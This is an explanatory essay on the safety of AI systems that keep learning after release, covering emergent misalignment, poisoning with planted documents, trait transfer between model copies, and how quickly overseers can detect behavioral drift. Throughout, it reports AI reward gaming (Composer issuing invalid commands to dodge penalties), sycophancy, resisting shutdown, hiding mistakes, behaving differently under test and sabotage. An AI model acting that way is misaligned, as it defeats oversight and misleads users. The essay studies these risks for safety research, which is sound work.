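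Before any learning, the model withstood 27% of the attacks. Putting earlier examples in its prompt didn't help, leaving it at 24%. The best version with weight updates reached 75%. That score covers scenarios the model had already trained on, so the better measure is its 61% on scenarios it hadn't yet encountered. This version used Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation and could reuse each recorded conversation in up to 50 updates. With a simpler training method, reuse helped up to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50 because the old recordings no longer matched what the model did.

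This was one small model on one kind of task, but a hundred conversations permanently changed how it responded to pressure. The change was an improvement here because the reward favored keeping to the rules.

### How few examples can change broad behavior

The best-known unwanted change is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

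The same code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, say for a class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip flaws into a customer's program. The 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers picked for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance.

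Smaller and more innocent-looking datasets can also have side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 datasets, typically of about 150 examples, that looked like ordinary training data but made a small model more likely to show one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. Many had the same effect on models of other sizes and from other developers. The collection doesn't show how often an ordinary set of 150 examples has such effects, because the researchers searched for datasets that did, and a dataset could qualify with a fairly small effect. The paper also cites an accidental case, in which a set of business-skill examples made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and Anthropic discovered this only after release.

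The size of the side effect seems to depend on how firmly the model learns the narrow lesson. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice about one subject and measured how often they gave bad advice about others. They varied the number of examples, the length of training and other settings. For each pair of subjects, nearly all the results fell close to one line,

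probit(rate on the other subject) = α + β × probit(rate on the trained subject),

where the probit turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Take invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.8 for β. A model that gives bad medical advice half the time would then give bad home-repair advice 31% of the time, and one that gives bad medical advice 90% of the time would do so 70% of the time.

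If the line also holds for more efficient learners, a model that learned a bad habit from ten examples as firmly as today's models do from thousands would show the same broad side effects. But a more efficient learner might be better at recognizing where a lesson stops applying. A trainee who learns to flatter one difficult client, for example, doesn't usually start flattering everyone. No such model exists, so neither possibility can be tested.

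Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task, on average, before misalignment became detectable. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would help, because coding skill and misalignment both kept growing in their 32-billion-parameter model. The linear relationship that Mukherjee and colleagues found implies that shorter training reduces misalignment mainly by reducing how much of the task the model learns. The distance between the training subject and the test questions may explain part of the disagreement. Insecure code is further from questions about ruling the world than medical advice is from home repair, and Schreiber and Goldstein also found that task learning and misalignment were harder to separate after medical training.

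### When the number of examples matters more than their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a hidden behavior (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

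The number of planted examples also decided the outcome in fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior. Anthropic cautions that the finding may not extend to larger models or more complex behavior.

Broad misalignment, by contrast, appears to depend on the proportion of bad examples. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment by Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) in which it appeared only if at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. The difference is probably that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so it doesn't contradict the planted behavior, whereas every honest answer is evidence against being dishonest. A large amount of good experience should therefore protect a learning system from general drift better than from a bad habit tied to a rare situation.

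### Whether larger models need fewer examples

Larger models usually change more after training on the same amount of bad data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models picked up harmful behavior faster on average, although Google's Gemma 2 models seemed to show the opposite trend. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in batches of 128, and looked for the last checkpoint at which a model was no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. The table converts training steps to a rough count of examples for every run that ended in misalignment.

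| Model | Parameters | Examples at last safe checkpoint | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 671 billion | 1,000 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 671 billion | 1,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 235 billion | 3,100 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 235 billion | 1,500 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3,600 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 4,100 | 100% |
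| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 4,600 | 98.5% |

Among the models already trained as assistants, the larger ones changed after fewer examples. But DeepSeek's base model, which had only been pretrained, needed the most examples to change despite its size. There were only seven runs, and the learning rates differed between models.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, which led Schreiber and Goldstein to suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters. That threshold can't apply to all kinds of data, since Mukherjee and colleagues got broad effects from bad medical advice in models with 7 billion parameters.

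The planted documents are weaker evidence on this question. The number required stayed about the same as models grew, but the larger models were also trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues infer that size may make a model more susceptible and so offset the dilution of the planted documents. Nobody has published the direct test, which would train models of very different sizes on the same mixture and count how many examples each needs to change its behavior by the same amount.

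### When the job does the training

The forum series "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents" describes what could go wrong if deployed agents learned well. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, starts with developers losing control over the training data. A developer can remove tasks that reward cheating from training, but an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulation when they work in sales.

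This problem has already appeared in Composer. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

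Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who need working code complain. Their argument is convincing for failures that users notice quickly, but it doesn't cover flattery, which users may enjoy, or a shortcut that causes trouble a year later.

Suppose that one task in a thousand rewards hiding a mistake and that an agent does 100 tasks a day. If learning to hide mistakes takes 10,000 of those rewarded tasks, a single agent would need about 270 years, and 10,000 agents that pool their experience would need ten days. If faster learning cut the requirement to ten, a single agent would need 100 days, and the pool would collect enough experience in about 15 minutes, though the model would change only at the next update. The calculation assumes that the other 999 tasks don't teach the opposite, which is more plausible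 for a habit tied to particular situations than for dishonesty in general.

When a model needs 10,000 experiences to learn a lesson, its weight changes come from data pooled across customers, and the developer has one new model to examine. If it needed only ten, each customer's copy could pick up habits from its own workplace, and a customer with a careless manager would soon have a different model from a customer with a strict one. One advantage of faster learning is that an investigator who knew which ten experiences had caused a habit could read them all in an afternoon.

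### Reflection that revises goals

The second concern in the post is that an agent might change its goals by thinking about them. The main example is what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do this when they move from everyday moral intuitions to utilitarianism, the view that only total welfare matters. The result can be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a plan to eliminate suffering by ending life.

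Several things could prompt such reflection. An agent told to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases where these goals conflict, and may resolve them by ranking one goal above the others. It may also face situations where it has no clear instructions. Developers may also ask for reflection. In the document it uses to shape Claude's character, for example, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse the values it describes after careful thought.

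The post argues that a capable agent must be able to question some of its goals, because good planning includes dropping subgoals that aren't worthwhile. This answers the possible objection that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. The post acknowledges that such an agent may still not question its highest goals, and that other researchers disagree.

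Faster learning would matter less for agents that keep notes, because they can already save a lasting conclusion to a file after one session of reflection. It would matter more for models that learn by updating their weights. If a model needs 10,000 experiences to learn something, an unusual conclusion from one long session hardly changes it, and only reasoning that recurs across thousands of sessions has much effect. If it needs only ten, reasoning from a few sessions could become part of its character, and nobody could find and delete it as they could a written note.

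This risk has the weakest evidence of the four. The post relies on analogies with philosophers and presents no experiment in which an agent revised its highest goals while working. The closest experimental result comes from comparing models fine-tuned on secretly insecure code with models fine-tuned on the same code written on request. It suggests that a model's general character can change with the apparent motive behind its behavior, but that change came from fine-tuning on thousands of examples, not from reflection.

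### Values that spread between copies

Copies of a chatbot can already influence one another through their users. The post cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopt in long conversations and that encourage users to post prompts recreating them elsewhere. With shared notes or weight updates, copies could influence one another without users. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen argues that a wish for long-term influence would spread more readily than other values, because the wish itself gives a copy a motive to pass it on.

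Values can also spread through data that look meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. This transfer works mainly between models that started from the same weights, as all copies of one product do.

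Suppose a service updates one shared model from a million conversations a day. If the model needs 10,000 conversations to learn a behavior, 1% of the day's conversations must show it, so many copies have to behave that way first. If it needs only ten, one copy behaving unusually could supply them all in a morning. The results with planted documents suggest that the other 999,990 conversations wouldn't offer much protection against a behavior that appears only in rare situations, though they should help more against a general change in values.

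The number is already one for notes, since any copy that reads a shared file can adopt its contents. The post generally presents text as safer than weight changes, but makes an exception here. An agent whose personality is stored in a few text files could start a new copy of itself by duplicating them, without stealing any weights.

### Relearning what the developer left out

Some developers filter their pretraining text to remove dangerous knowledge, such as details about biological weapons. They could also remove descriptions of the systems that monitor the model. Filtering offers less protection if the model can learn the missing material after it is deployed.

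Filtering a subject out of pretraining data gives considerable protection with today's models. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that filtered models resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about it. However, the models could use the same information when it appeared in their prompt, so filtering does not stop a model from using what it can look up.

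This safeguard depends on low sample efficiency, because it lasts only as long as a model needs a lot of data to relearn the subject. A model that could learn a subject from ten documents might do so while doing ordinary research for a user. A second filter could block such documents during use, but it would check them one at a time, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset before training. According to the post, filtering pretraining data still has some value, since what a model reads early may shape its later tendencies.

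### What might contain the drift

According to the post, these risks would be much smaller if a system couldn't move far from the version its developer tested and if people could read what it had learned. The post also expresses hope for sturdier character training, which teaches a model stable values and could continue in small amounts each day after release.

Restricting how many weights change during learning may not limit how much a model's behavior changes. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, the slope β, which measures how strongly bad advice carries over to other subjects, differed by at most 0.13 between the two. Training only the last three layers worked better, lowering the slope by a median of 0.28, but it did not reduce the spread of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement)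 to other subjects.

A person or a monitoring program can find a bad lesson in readable notes and delete it, but reading a lesson doesn't always reveal its effects. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers 64 of their datasets and asked them to pick the behavior each one caused. The researchers were right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading AI model was right 86% of the time. Those datasets changed a model's weights, whereas the effect of a note is probably easier to foresee because the model reads it as an instruction or a fact.

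The evidence on character training is mixed. Betley and colleagues cite findings that emergent misalignment is stronger in models without safety training and that a small amount of harmless training afterward reduces it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, however, the models that behaved best at the start worsened the most, though this may only mean that they are more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

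In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan suggests making some of a model's knowledge much harder to change than the rest. She draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, with logic and basic values near the center and everyday facts at the edge, where they meet experience. The brain seems to work similarly, absorbing new facts quickly when they fit what it already knows and more slowly when they don't. A model built this way might learn a client's filing system from one example but still need overwhelming evidence to become less honest. Methods already exist for protecting the weights that matter most to old skills, but Chan leaves open whether they could protect values and how to make sure the protected values are the right ones.

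Commercial pressure may work against all of these limits. According to the post, companies will probably keep agents with unlimited weight updates mostly to themselves and release tested snapshots. The post also says that developers of open models may release the unlimited learners, and that others might follow if these turned out to be much more capable. Steven Byrnes doubts that language models can invent whole new fields, but says that if they can, they will need to keep changing their weights to do it, because centuries of new ideas won't fit in a prompt.

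## The time available to detect a change in behavior

A system that keeps learning can pick up a bad habit after its release tests, so overseers have to notice the habit while the system is in use. The detection delay is the time from when a new behavior first appears to when someone discovers it. The detection window is the period in which overseers can find and correct the behavior before it does serious harm. A calculation with invented numbers shows how faster learning affects each.

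### Random review

Suppose a system handles 10,000 interactions a day and people review a random 1% of them, or 100. The system has learned a fault, such as hiding a mistake from a client, that appears once in 1,000 interactions, or ten times a day. Assume reviewers always recognize the fault when they see it. The chance of missing it in n reviews is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% after about 3,000 reviews. Reviewers therefore need about 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

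That assumes the fault occurs at its full rate from the start. Suppose its rate instead rises steadily from zero to 1 in 1,000 as the system learns. A slow learner needs 1,000,000 experiences, or 100 days of traffic, to reach the full rate, while a fast learner needs 10,000, or one day. The slow learner's fault is 95% likely to have been seen at least once by day 77, when it has reached 77% of its final rate. The fast learner's fault is 95% likely to have been seen by day 30, after 29 days at its full rate.

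Both learners have committed about 300 faults by then. If a system has committed F faults and reviewers read a share r of all interactions, the chance that they have seen at least one fault is about

1 − e<sup>−rF</sup>.

This formula doesn't include learning speed. With r at 1%, a 95% chance of detection requires 300 faults, whether the system commits them over 77 days or 30. On average, reviewers first catch a fault after the system has committed about 100. Under random review, faster learning therefore doesn't raise the number of faults before discovery, but it removes the stage in which the fault is only partly formed.

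| Experiences needed | Days to full strength | Day when a sighting becomes 95% likely | Days already at full strength | Chance of a sighting before full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 77 | 0 | 99% |
| 300,000 | 30 | 45 | 15 | 78% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 30 | 29 | 5% |

The last column matters most if only the fully formed behavior can do serious harm. For example, an agent learning to hide its mistakes may at first be so clumsy that clients notice, and become dangerous only once it hides them well. In that case, the detection window is 100 days for the slow learner and one day for the fast one. To have a 95% chance of finding the fast learner's fault within that day, reviewers would have to read about 60% of all interactions.

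The total harm can also differ, even though the number of faults is the same. If each fault's harm is proportional to how far the fault has developed, the slow learner's first 300 faults do as much harm as about 155 fully developed ones. The fast learner's first 300 do as much harm as 298, nearly twice the slow learner's total.

All of this assumes that the slow fault develops steadily, but learning can be abrupt, as it was on some of Je and Raffel's fine-tuning tasks. If a learner shows no sign of the fault for 90 days and then develops all of it in the next ten, overseers get no more warning than they would with a learner that needs only 100,000 experiences.

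### Monthly tests and private assistants

Fast learning hinders detection more under periodic tests than under random review. If overseers test the system every 30 days, 30% of the slow change happens between two tests, so they can watch the fault grow and step in before it is complete, but the entire fast change can happen between two tests.

Suppose each test uses 3,000 prompts, the same number as are reviewed in a month, and the prompts provoke the fault as often as ordinary use does. If learning begins just after a test, the next test has a 59% chance of revealing the slow fault, when the system has committed only 45 faulty acts. There is a 93% chance that one of the first two tests will have revealed it, by which time the system has committed 180. The first test has a 95% chance of revealing the fast fault, but the system has committed 295 faulty acts by then. The average difference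 is smaller, because some fast changes begin shortly before a test.

Random review works much worse for an assistant that learns from a single user. At 50 interactions a day, a 1% review covers one interaction every two days, so 3,000 reviews would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. The assistant would commit the same 300 faults in that time, but its user would have replaced it long before then. Reviewing every interaction would cut the delay to 60 days and the number of faults to three. An automated monitor could review them all, if it could recognize the fault.

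Pooling reviews across many assistants helps only if they share the fault. Two hundred such assistants produce 10,000 interactions a day, so a fault that all of them share would again take 30 days to find. If only one in ten has it, finding it would take 300 days. If each assistant has a different fault, finding one gives reviewers little information about the other 199.

Faster learning makes such separate faults more likely. One assistant with 50 interactions a day would need 55 years to collect a million experiences, but only about five hours to collect ten.

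### Telling a change from ordinary errors

So far, seeing a behavior once has been enough to prove that something is wrong. But most systems already make some mistakes, flatter some users and refuse some harmless requests, so overseers have to work out whether the rate of these behaviors has risen. Statisticians have studied this problem, called sequential change detection, since the 1950s.

A standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total W of the evidence for a change. After each observation x, it computes

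W = max(0, previous W + ln(P₁(x) / P₀(x))),

where P₀ is the probability of that observation under normal behavior and P₁ its probability after the change. Ordinary observations push the total down, and suspicious ones push it up. The floor at zero prevents months of good behavior from canceling out fresh evidence of a problem. When W passes a chosen threshold, the method raises an alarm.

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of random numbers. After 500 observations, their average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see in a plot. CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but with a threshold of 1 it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

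Gary Lorden developed the first theory of the best possible worst-case delay in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

delay = ln(γ) / D,

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and D is the average information that each observation gives about the change. If reviewers simply mark each interaction as good or bad, and the share of bad ones rises from p to q, then

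D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose reviewers of the system with 10,000 interactions a day read 100 of them daily and normally find errors in 1%, and the error rate suddenly doubles to 2%. D is then 0.0039. If the overseers accept one false alarm a year, γ is 36,500 reviews and its logarithm is 10.5. The delay is 10.5 / 0.0039, or about 2,700 reviews, which takes 27 days. The table gives the delay for other increases.

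| New error rate | Information per review | Delay in days | Extra errors before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 96 | 4,800 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 8 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.0413 | 2.5 | 1,000 |

If the increase is half a percentage point instead of 1, the delay is more than three times as long. The tolerance for false alarms matters much less. Accepting one false alarm a month instead of one a year would shorten the 27-day delay only to about 20 days.

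Slow learning can be worse here because small increases are so hard to detect. If the error rate rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 100 days, adding up the information from each day gives a detection delay of about 91 days and 4,100 extra errors, compared with 2,700 for the sudden change. Fast and slow learners therefore produce equal numbers of faults before discovery in the special case where a single sighting is enough to reveal the change. When a fault looks like an ordinary error, overseers may catch a fast learner after fewer faults than a slow one.

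The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives an example of a change that could escape notice. A coding assistant refuses some requests, and users object that they are security professionals. Many of them are, so the assistant, which learns from user satisfaction, refuses a little less often each week. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single conversation.

Overseers also can't treat every departure from the released version as a fault, because a learning system is supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that kept notes and exchanged answers to questions, and the correct answers to some of the questions changed over time. A monitor that compared the group with a fixed early period raised repeated alarms as the agents legitimately learned, while one that used the latest 200 steps as its baseline avoided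 most of those alarms.

The researchers then made one agent start giving a set phrase instead of real answers. The moving baseline clearly revealed the sabotage when it built up over 10 steps, but mostly failed to reveal it when it built up over 800. The slower sabotage also did more lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. If they are right, overseers who want to allow useful learning will have particular trouble noticing slow harmful learning.

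### How well real detectors do

The delay formula assumes a detector that knows exactly how behavior looks before and after the change. Real detectors do much worse. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up partway through an answer. Each token of invented text carried about 3.5 units of information. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is ln(100) / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

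The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. Including missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detector's score, which used less than a quarter of the available information. The 27 days in the worked example could likewise be far too short if reviewers' judgments are noisy or the overseers don't know what kind of error to count.

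A gradual decline over a conversation is also difficult to detect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Another rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations that hadn't drifted. In a separate test, no version of the detectors caught more than 7% of the changes. Answers had been getting worse from the first turn even in normal conversations, so the detectors had no stable baseline.

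The interactions also aren't independent. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes scoring each interaction for a property such as safety or accuracy and running change detection on the scores. But a user's next question depends on the last answer, and several users may be reacting to the same news. One hundred reviews from a single long conversation therefore usually provide less information about the system than one hundred from separate conversations, so the delay is longer than the simple formula predicts.

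Detection is easier when overseers can choose the prompts. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that compares a model's answers with those of an earlier version and adds prompts until the evidence is strong enough. Overseers can set how much change to tolerate. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with a few hundred prompts, but someone has to decide in advance which behavior to measure.

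*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test that needs no such decision. The test sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the test compares averages over several requests. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year.

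This test shows that a model has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. That is useful for a model that should stay fixed, but a model that updates its weights every day could trigger the test every day. The test was also less reliable when fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, as it did in CLaaS, the research system that learned to resist manipulation.

### What breaks the illustration

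Reviewers don't recognize every fault they see. If they recognize one in five, the system will produce 1,500 faults over 150 days before they have a 95% chance of discovery, instead of 300 faults over 30 days. Automated monitors can read far more than reviewers, but Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate them on the released version of the system. As the system learns, a monitor may raise alarms about things the system now handles correctly and miss new kinds of failure.

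Faults can also come in clusters. If only ten customers trigger a fault, reviewers who read every interaction of a random 1% of customers have a 90% chance of never seeing it, however often it happens. One fault can also do more harm than the other 299 together, so the number of faults before discovery can be a poor guide to the damage.

Developers can try to forecast faults that are too rare to find by review. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each of several hundred test questions was to produce a dangerous answer, even if it rarely did. Much of the risk came from a few questions. The researchers fitted a line to the ten riskiest and extended it to predict how risky the worst question would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within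 a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts assume that the model and the mix of questions stay the same, so they would go out of date as a system learned.

The most serious problem is a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it. If a fault appears a tenth as often in tests as in use, the tests need ten times as many prompts to detect it. If it never appears in tests, no number of prompts will reveal it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a system could learn this difference without any intent to deceive, because formal, systematic questions tend to come from testers. Reviewing ordinary interactions afterward is safer, because the system usually can't tell which ones people will read. It could still learn that reviewers read some customers' interactions more often than others.

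### Three recorded delays

Records of three incidents show how long it can take to notice and correct a change. Only the first involved a system that changed through use.

| Incident | Source of the behavior | Time until noticed | Time until corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Users' messages, partly through simple repetition | Hours | 16 hours, by shutting it down |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | A developer update | About 3 days | About 5 days |
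| OpenAI's "goblins", 2025–26 | Training of successive models | Within weeks | More than 4 months |

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Users deliberately fed it offensive messages, and it soon began posting racist and sexist ones. Microsoft first deleted individual tweets, then suspended the account after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. The company apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (Microsoft, 2016). In many of the worst tweets, Tay was repeating what users had told it to repeat, so it is unclear how much it had learned.

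Tay posted in public, so thousands of people were effectively reviewing its output. In the terms of the illustration, r was close to 1, and a handful of faults was enough for someone to notice the change. A private assistant that picked up the same habits from one user might have no other readers.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

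This was a developer update, not continual learning, but for users it resembled the fast case because the change was complete when it arrived. A shortage of data can't explain the delay, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even if each user sent only one message a week, a fault in one of every 1,000 replies would have appeared about 70,000 times a day.

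The fault was hard to recognize. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, the model did well on general tests, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The update had added, among other changes, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. A system that learned continually from such ratings would have the same problem, because users' approval would both teach it to flatter and make the flattery look like an improvement.

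The third case was mostly harmless but took much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a safety researcher who had noticed the habit asked colleagues to check, and they found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. That didn't seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after the habit became more common with GPT-5.4.

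The cause was a reward that was meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality but also favored answers that mentioned creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 27 times its share of responses. In the illustration, reviewers who knew to look at such a group would need about 110 reviews instead of 3,000 to find the fault. But the mentions also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, partly because developers reused the model's writing as training examples.

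OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too, so the company had to add an instruction against it in Codex, its coding agent. By then, users were posting conversations full of goblins. Futurism's *Creature Feature* notes that OpenAI published its explanation after the habit attracted media attention.

People could now see the behavior easily, but the correction still came too late for the next model. This problem could be much worse for a system that updates continually. If it updated about every five hours, as Cursor's does, it would go through about 14 versions in the three days OpenAI took to recognize GPT-4o's flattery, and more than 500 in the roughly four months it took to trace the goblins.

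## Testing, correcting and regulating systems that keep learning

By the time OpenAI had traced the source of the goblin behavior, its next model already had it. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing systems before release to see where their learning could lead.

### Testing paths of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its behavioral profile, which covers what it can do, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, and what it tends to do, such as refusing to write it. After release, the profiles of copies with different users will change in different ways. Evaluators should therefore map the profiles a system could reach, estimate how likely each one is, and forecast how a particular copy's profile will change.

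They would do the mapping in a sandbox, an artificial environment where the system can learn without affecting real users. Suppose they start 500 copies of an office assistant, each with its own simulated employer. Some copies get a fixed script, which lets evaluators repeat a situation exactly or try to corrupt the assistant on purpose. Some deal with simulated people who react to what the assistant does, and others choose their own next task. After every 50 sessions, the evaluators pause the assistant's learning while they test its skills and habits. Without the pause, the assistant could learn to pass the tests by taking them, a danger the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also describes.

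The sandbox results then serve as training data for a monitor that takes the system's current state and likely next experiences and predicts the profile a later test would find. After release, the monitor might warn that an assistant whose client praises optimistic forecasts will probably be understating risks within 30 sessions. It should also report how uncertain it is. Pacchiardi and colleagues give only one working example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behavior shifts as evidence builds up in its prompt. This is much easier than predicting the effects of learning that changes the weights.

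Other researchers have built some tests for systems that keep learning. *ContinualDrive* (2026) presents a benchmark for successive weight updates to the program that plans a self-driving car's movements. It compares each update with the original version, counts the situations that the new version handles worse, and repeats the training with different random seeds to separate the effect of training order from chance. Comparing each update only with the one before it can miss slow change. For example, a refusal rate that falls by half a percentage point with each update, too little to stand out, is 20 points lower after 40 updates. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, describes a benchmark in which agents repeatedly query unfamiliar databases, sometimes after the structure of the database has changed. It measures whether the agents improve with experience, but not what else changes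 in them.

Faster learning would make it easier to test how any one sequence of experiences changes a system. If a system changes only after a million experiences, evaluators have to simulate all of them to see the result, but if it needs only ten, they could see the result the same afternoon. However, they would have many more sequences to consider, because almost any ten experiences could change the system.

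### Why forecasts could fail

Sandbox tests of a system that keeps learning help only if the system develops in similar ways in real use. Pacchiardi and colleagues see two obstacles to this, both familiar from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

Small differences may grow. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference d₀ between two starting states grows roughly as d₀ × e<sup>λt</sup>, where t is time and λ measures how quickly the states separate. If a forecast is useful until the difference reaches Δ, it is useful for a time

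T = ln(Δ / d₀) / λ.

Suppose the difference between two copies of an assistant doubles every ten sessions. Measuring their starting states 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 sessions, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such divergence plausible in learning systems, but nobody knows how common it is.

A system may also settle into a stable state that no test reached. An assistant that flatters its user may get praise for it, and the praise keeps it flattering. Copies that don't start out flattering never enter this loop, so testing them won't reveal it. If one history of use in 10,000 ends in such a state, a test of 500 sandbox copies has about a 5% chance of finding a case, while a product with a million users would produce about 100.

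A single example can prove that either problem exists, but ruling one out would require knowing every possible path. Attackers make both problems worse because they can search for rare input sequences that ordinary users never produce.

### Limits, rollback and readable memory

Developers can reduce these problems by using an update rule that brings different states of a system closer together. If two copies receive the same new experiences and each update shrinks the difference between them by 10%, only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 updates, so small errors in a forecast die out. But old lessons fade too, so an assistant built this way might forget in the fall what a client taught it in the spring.

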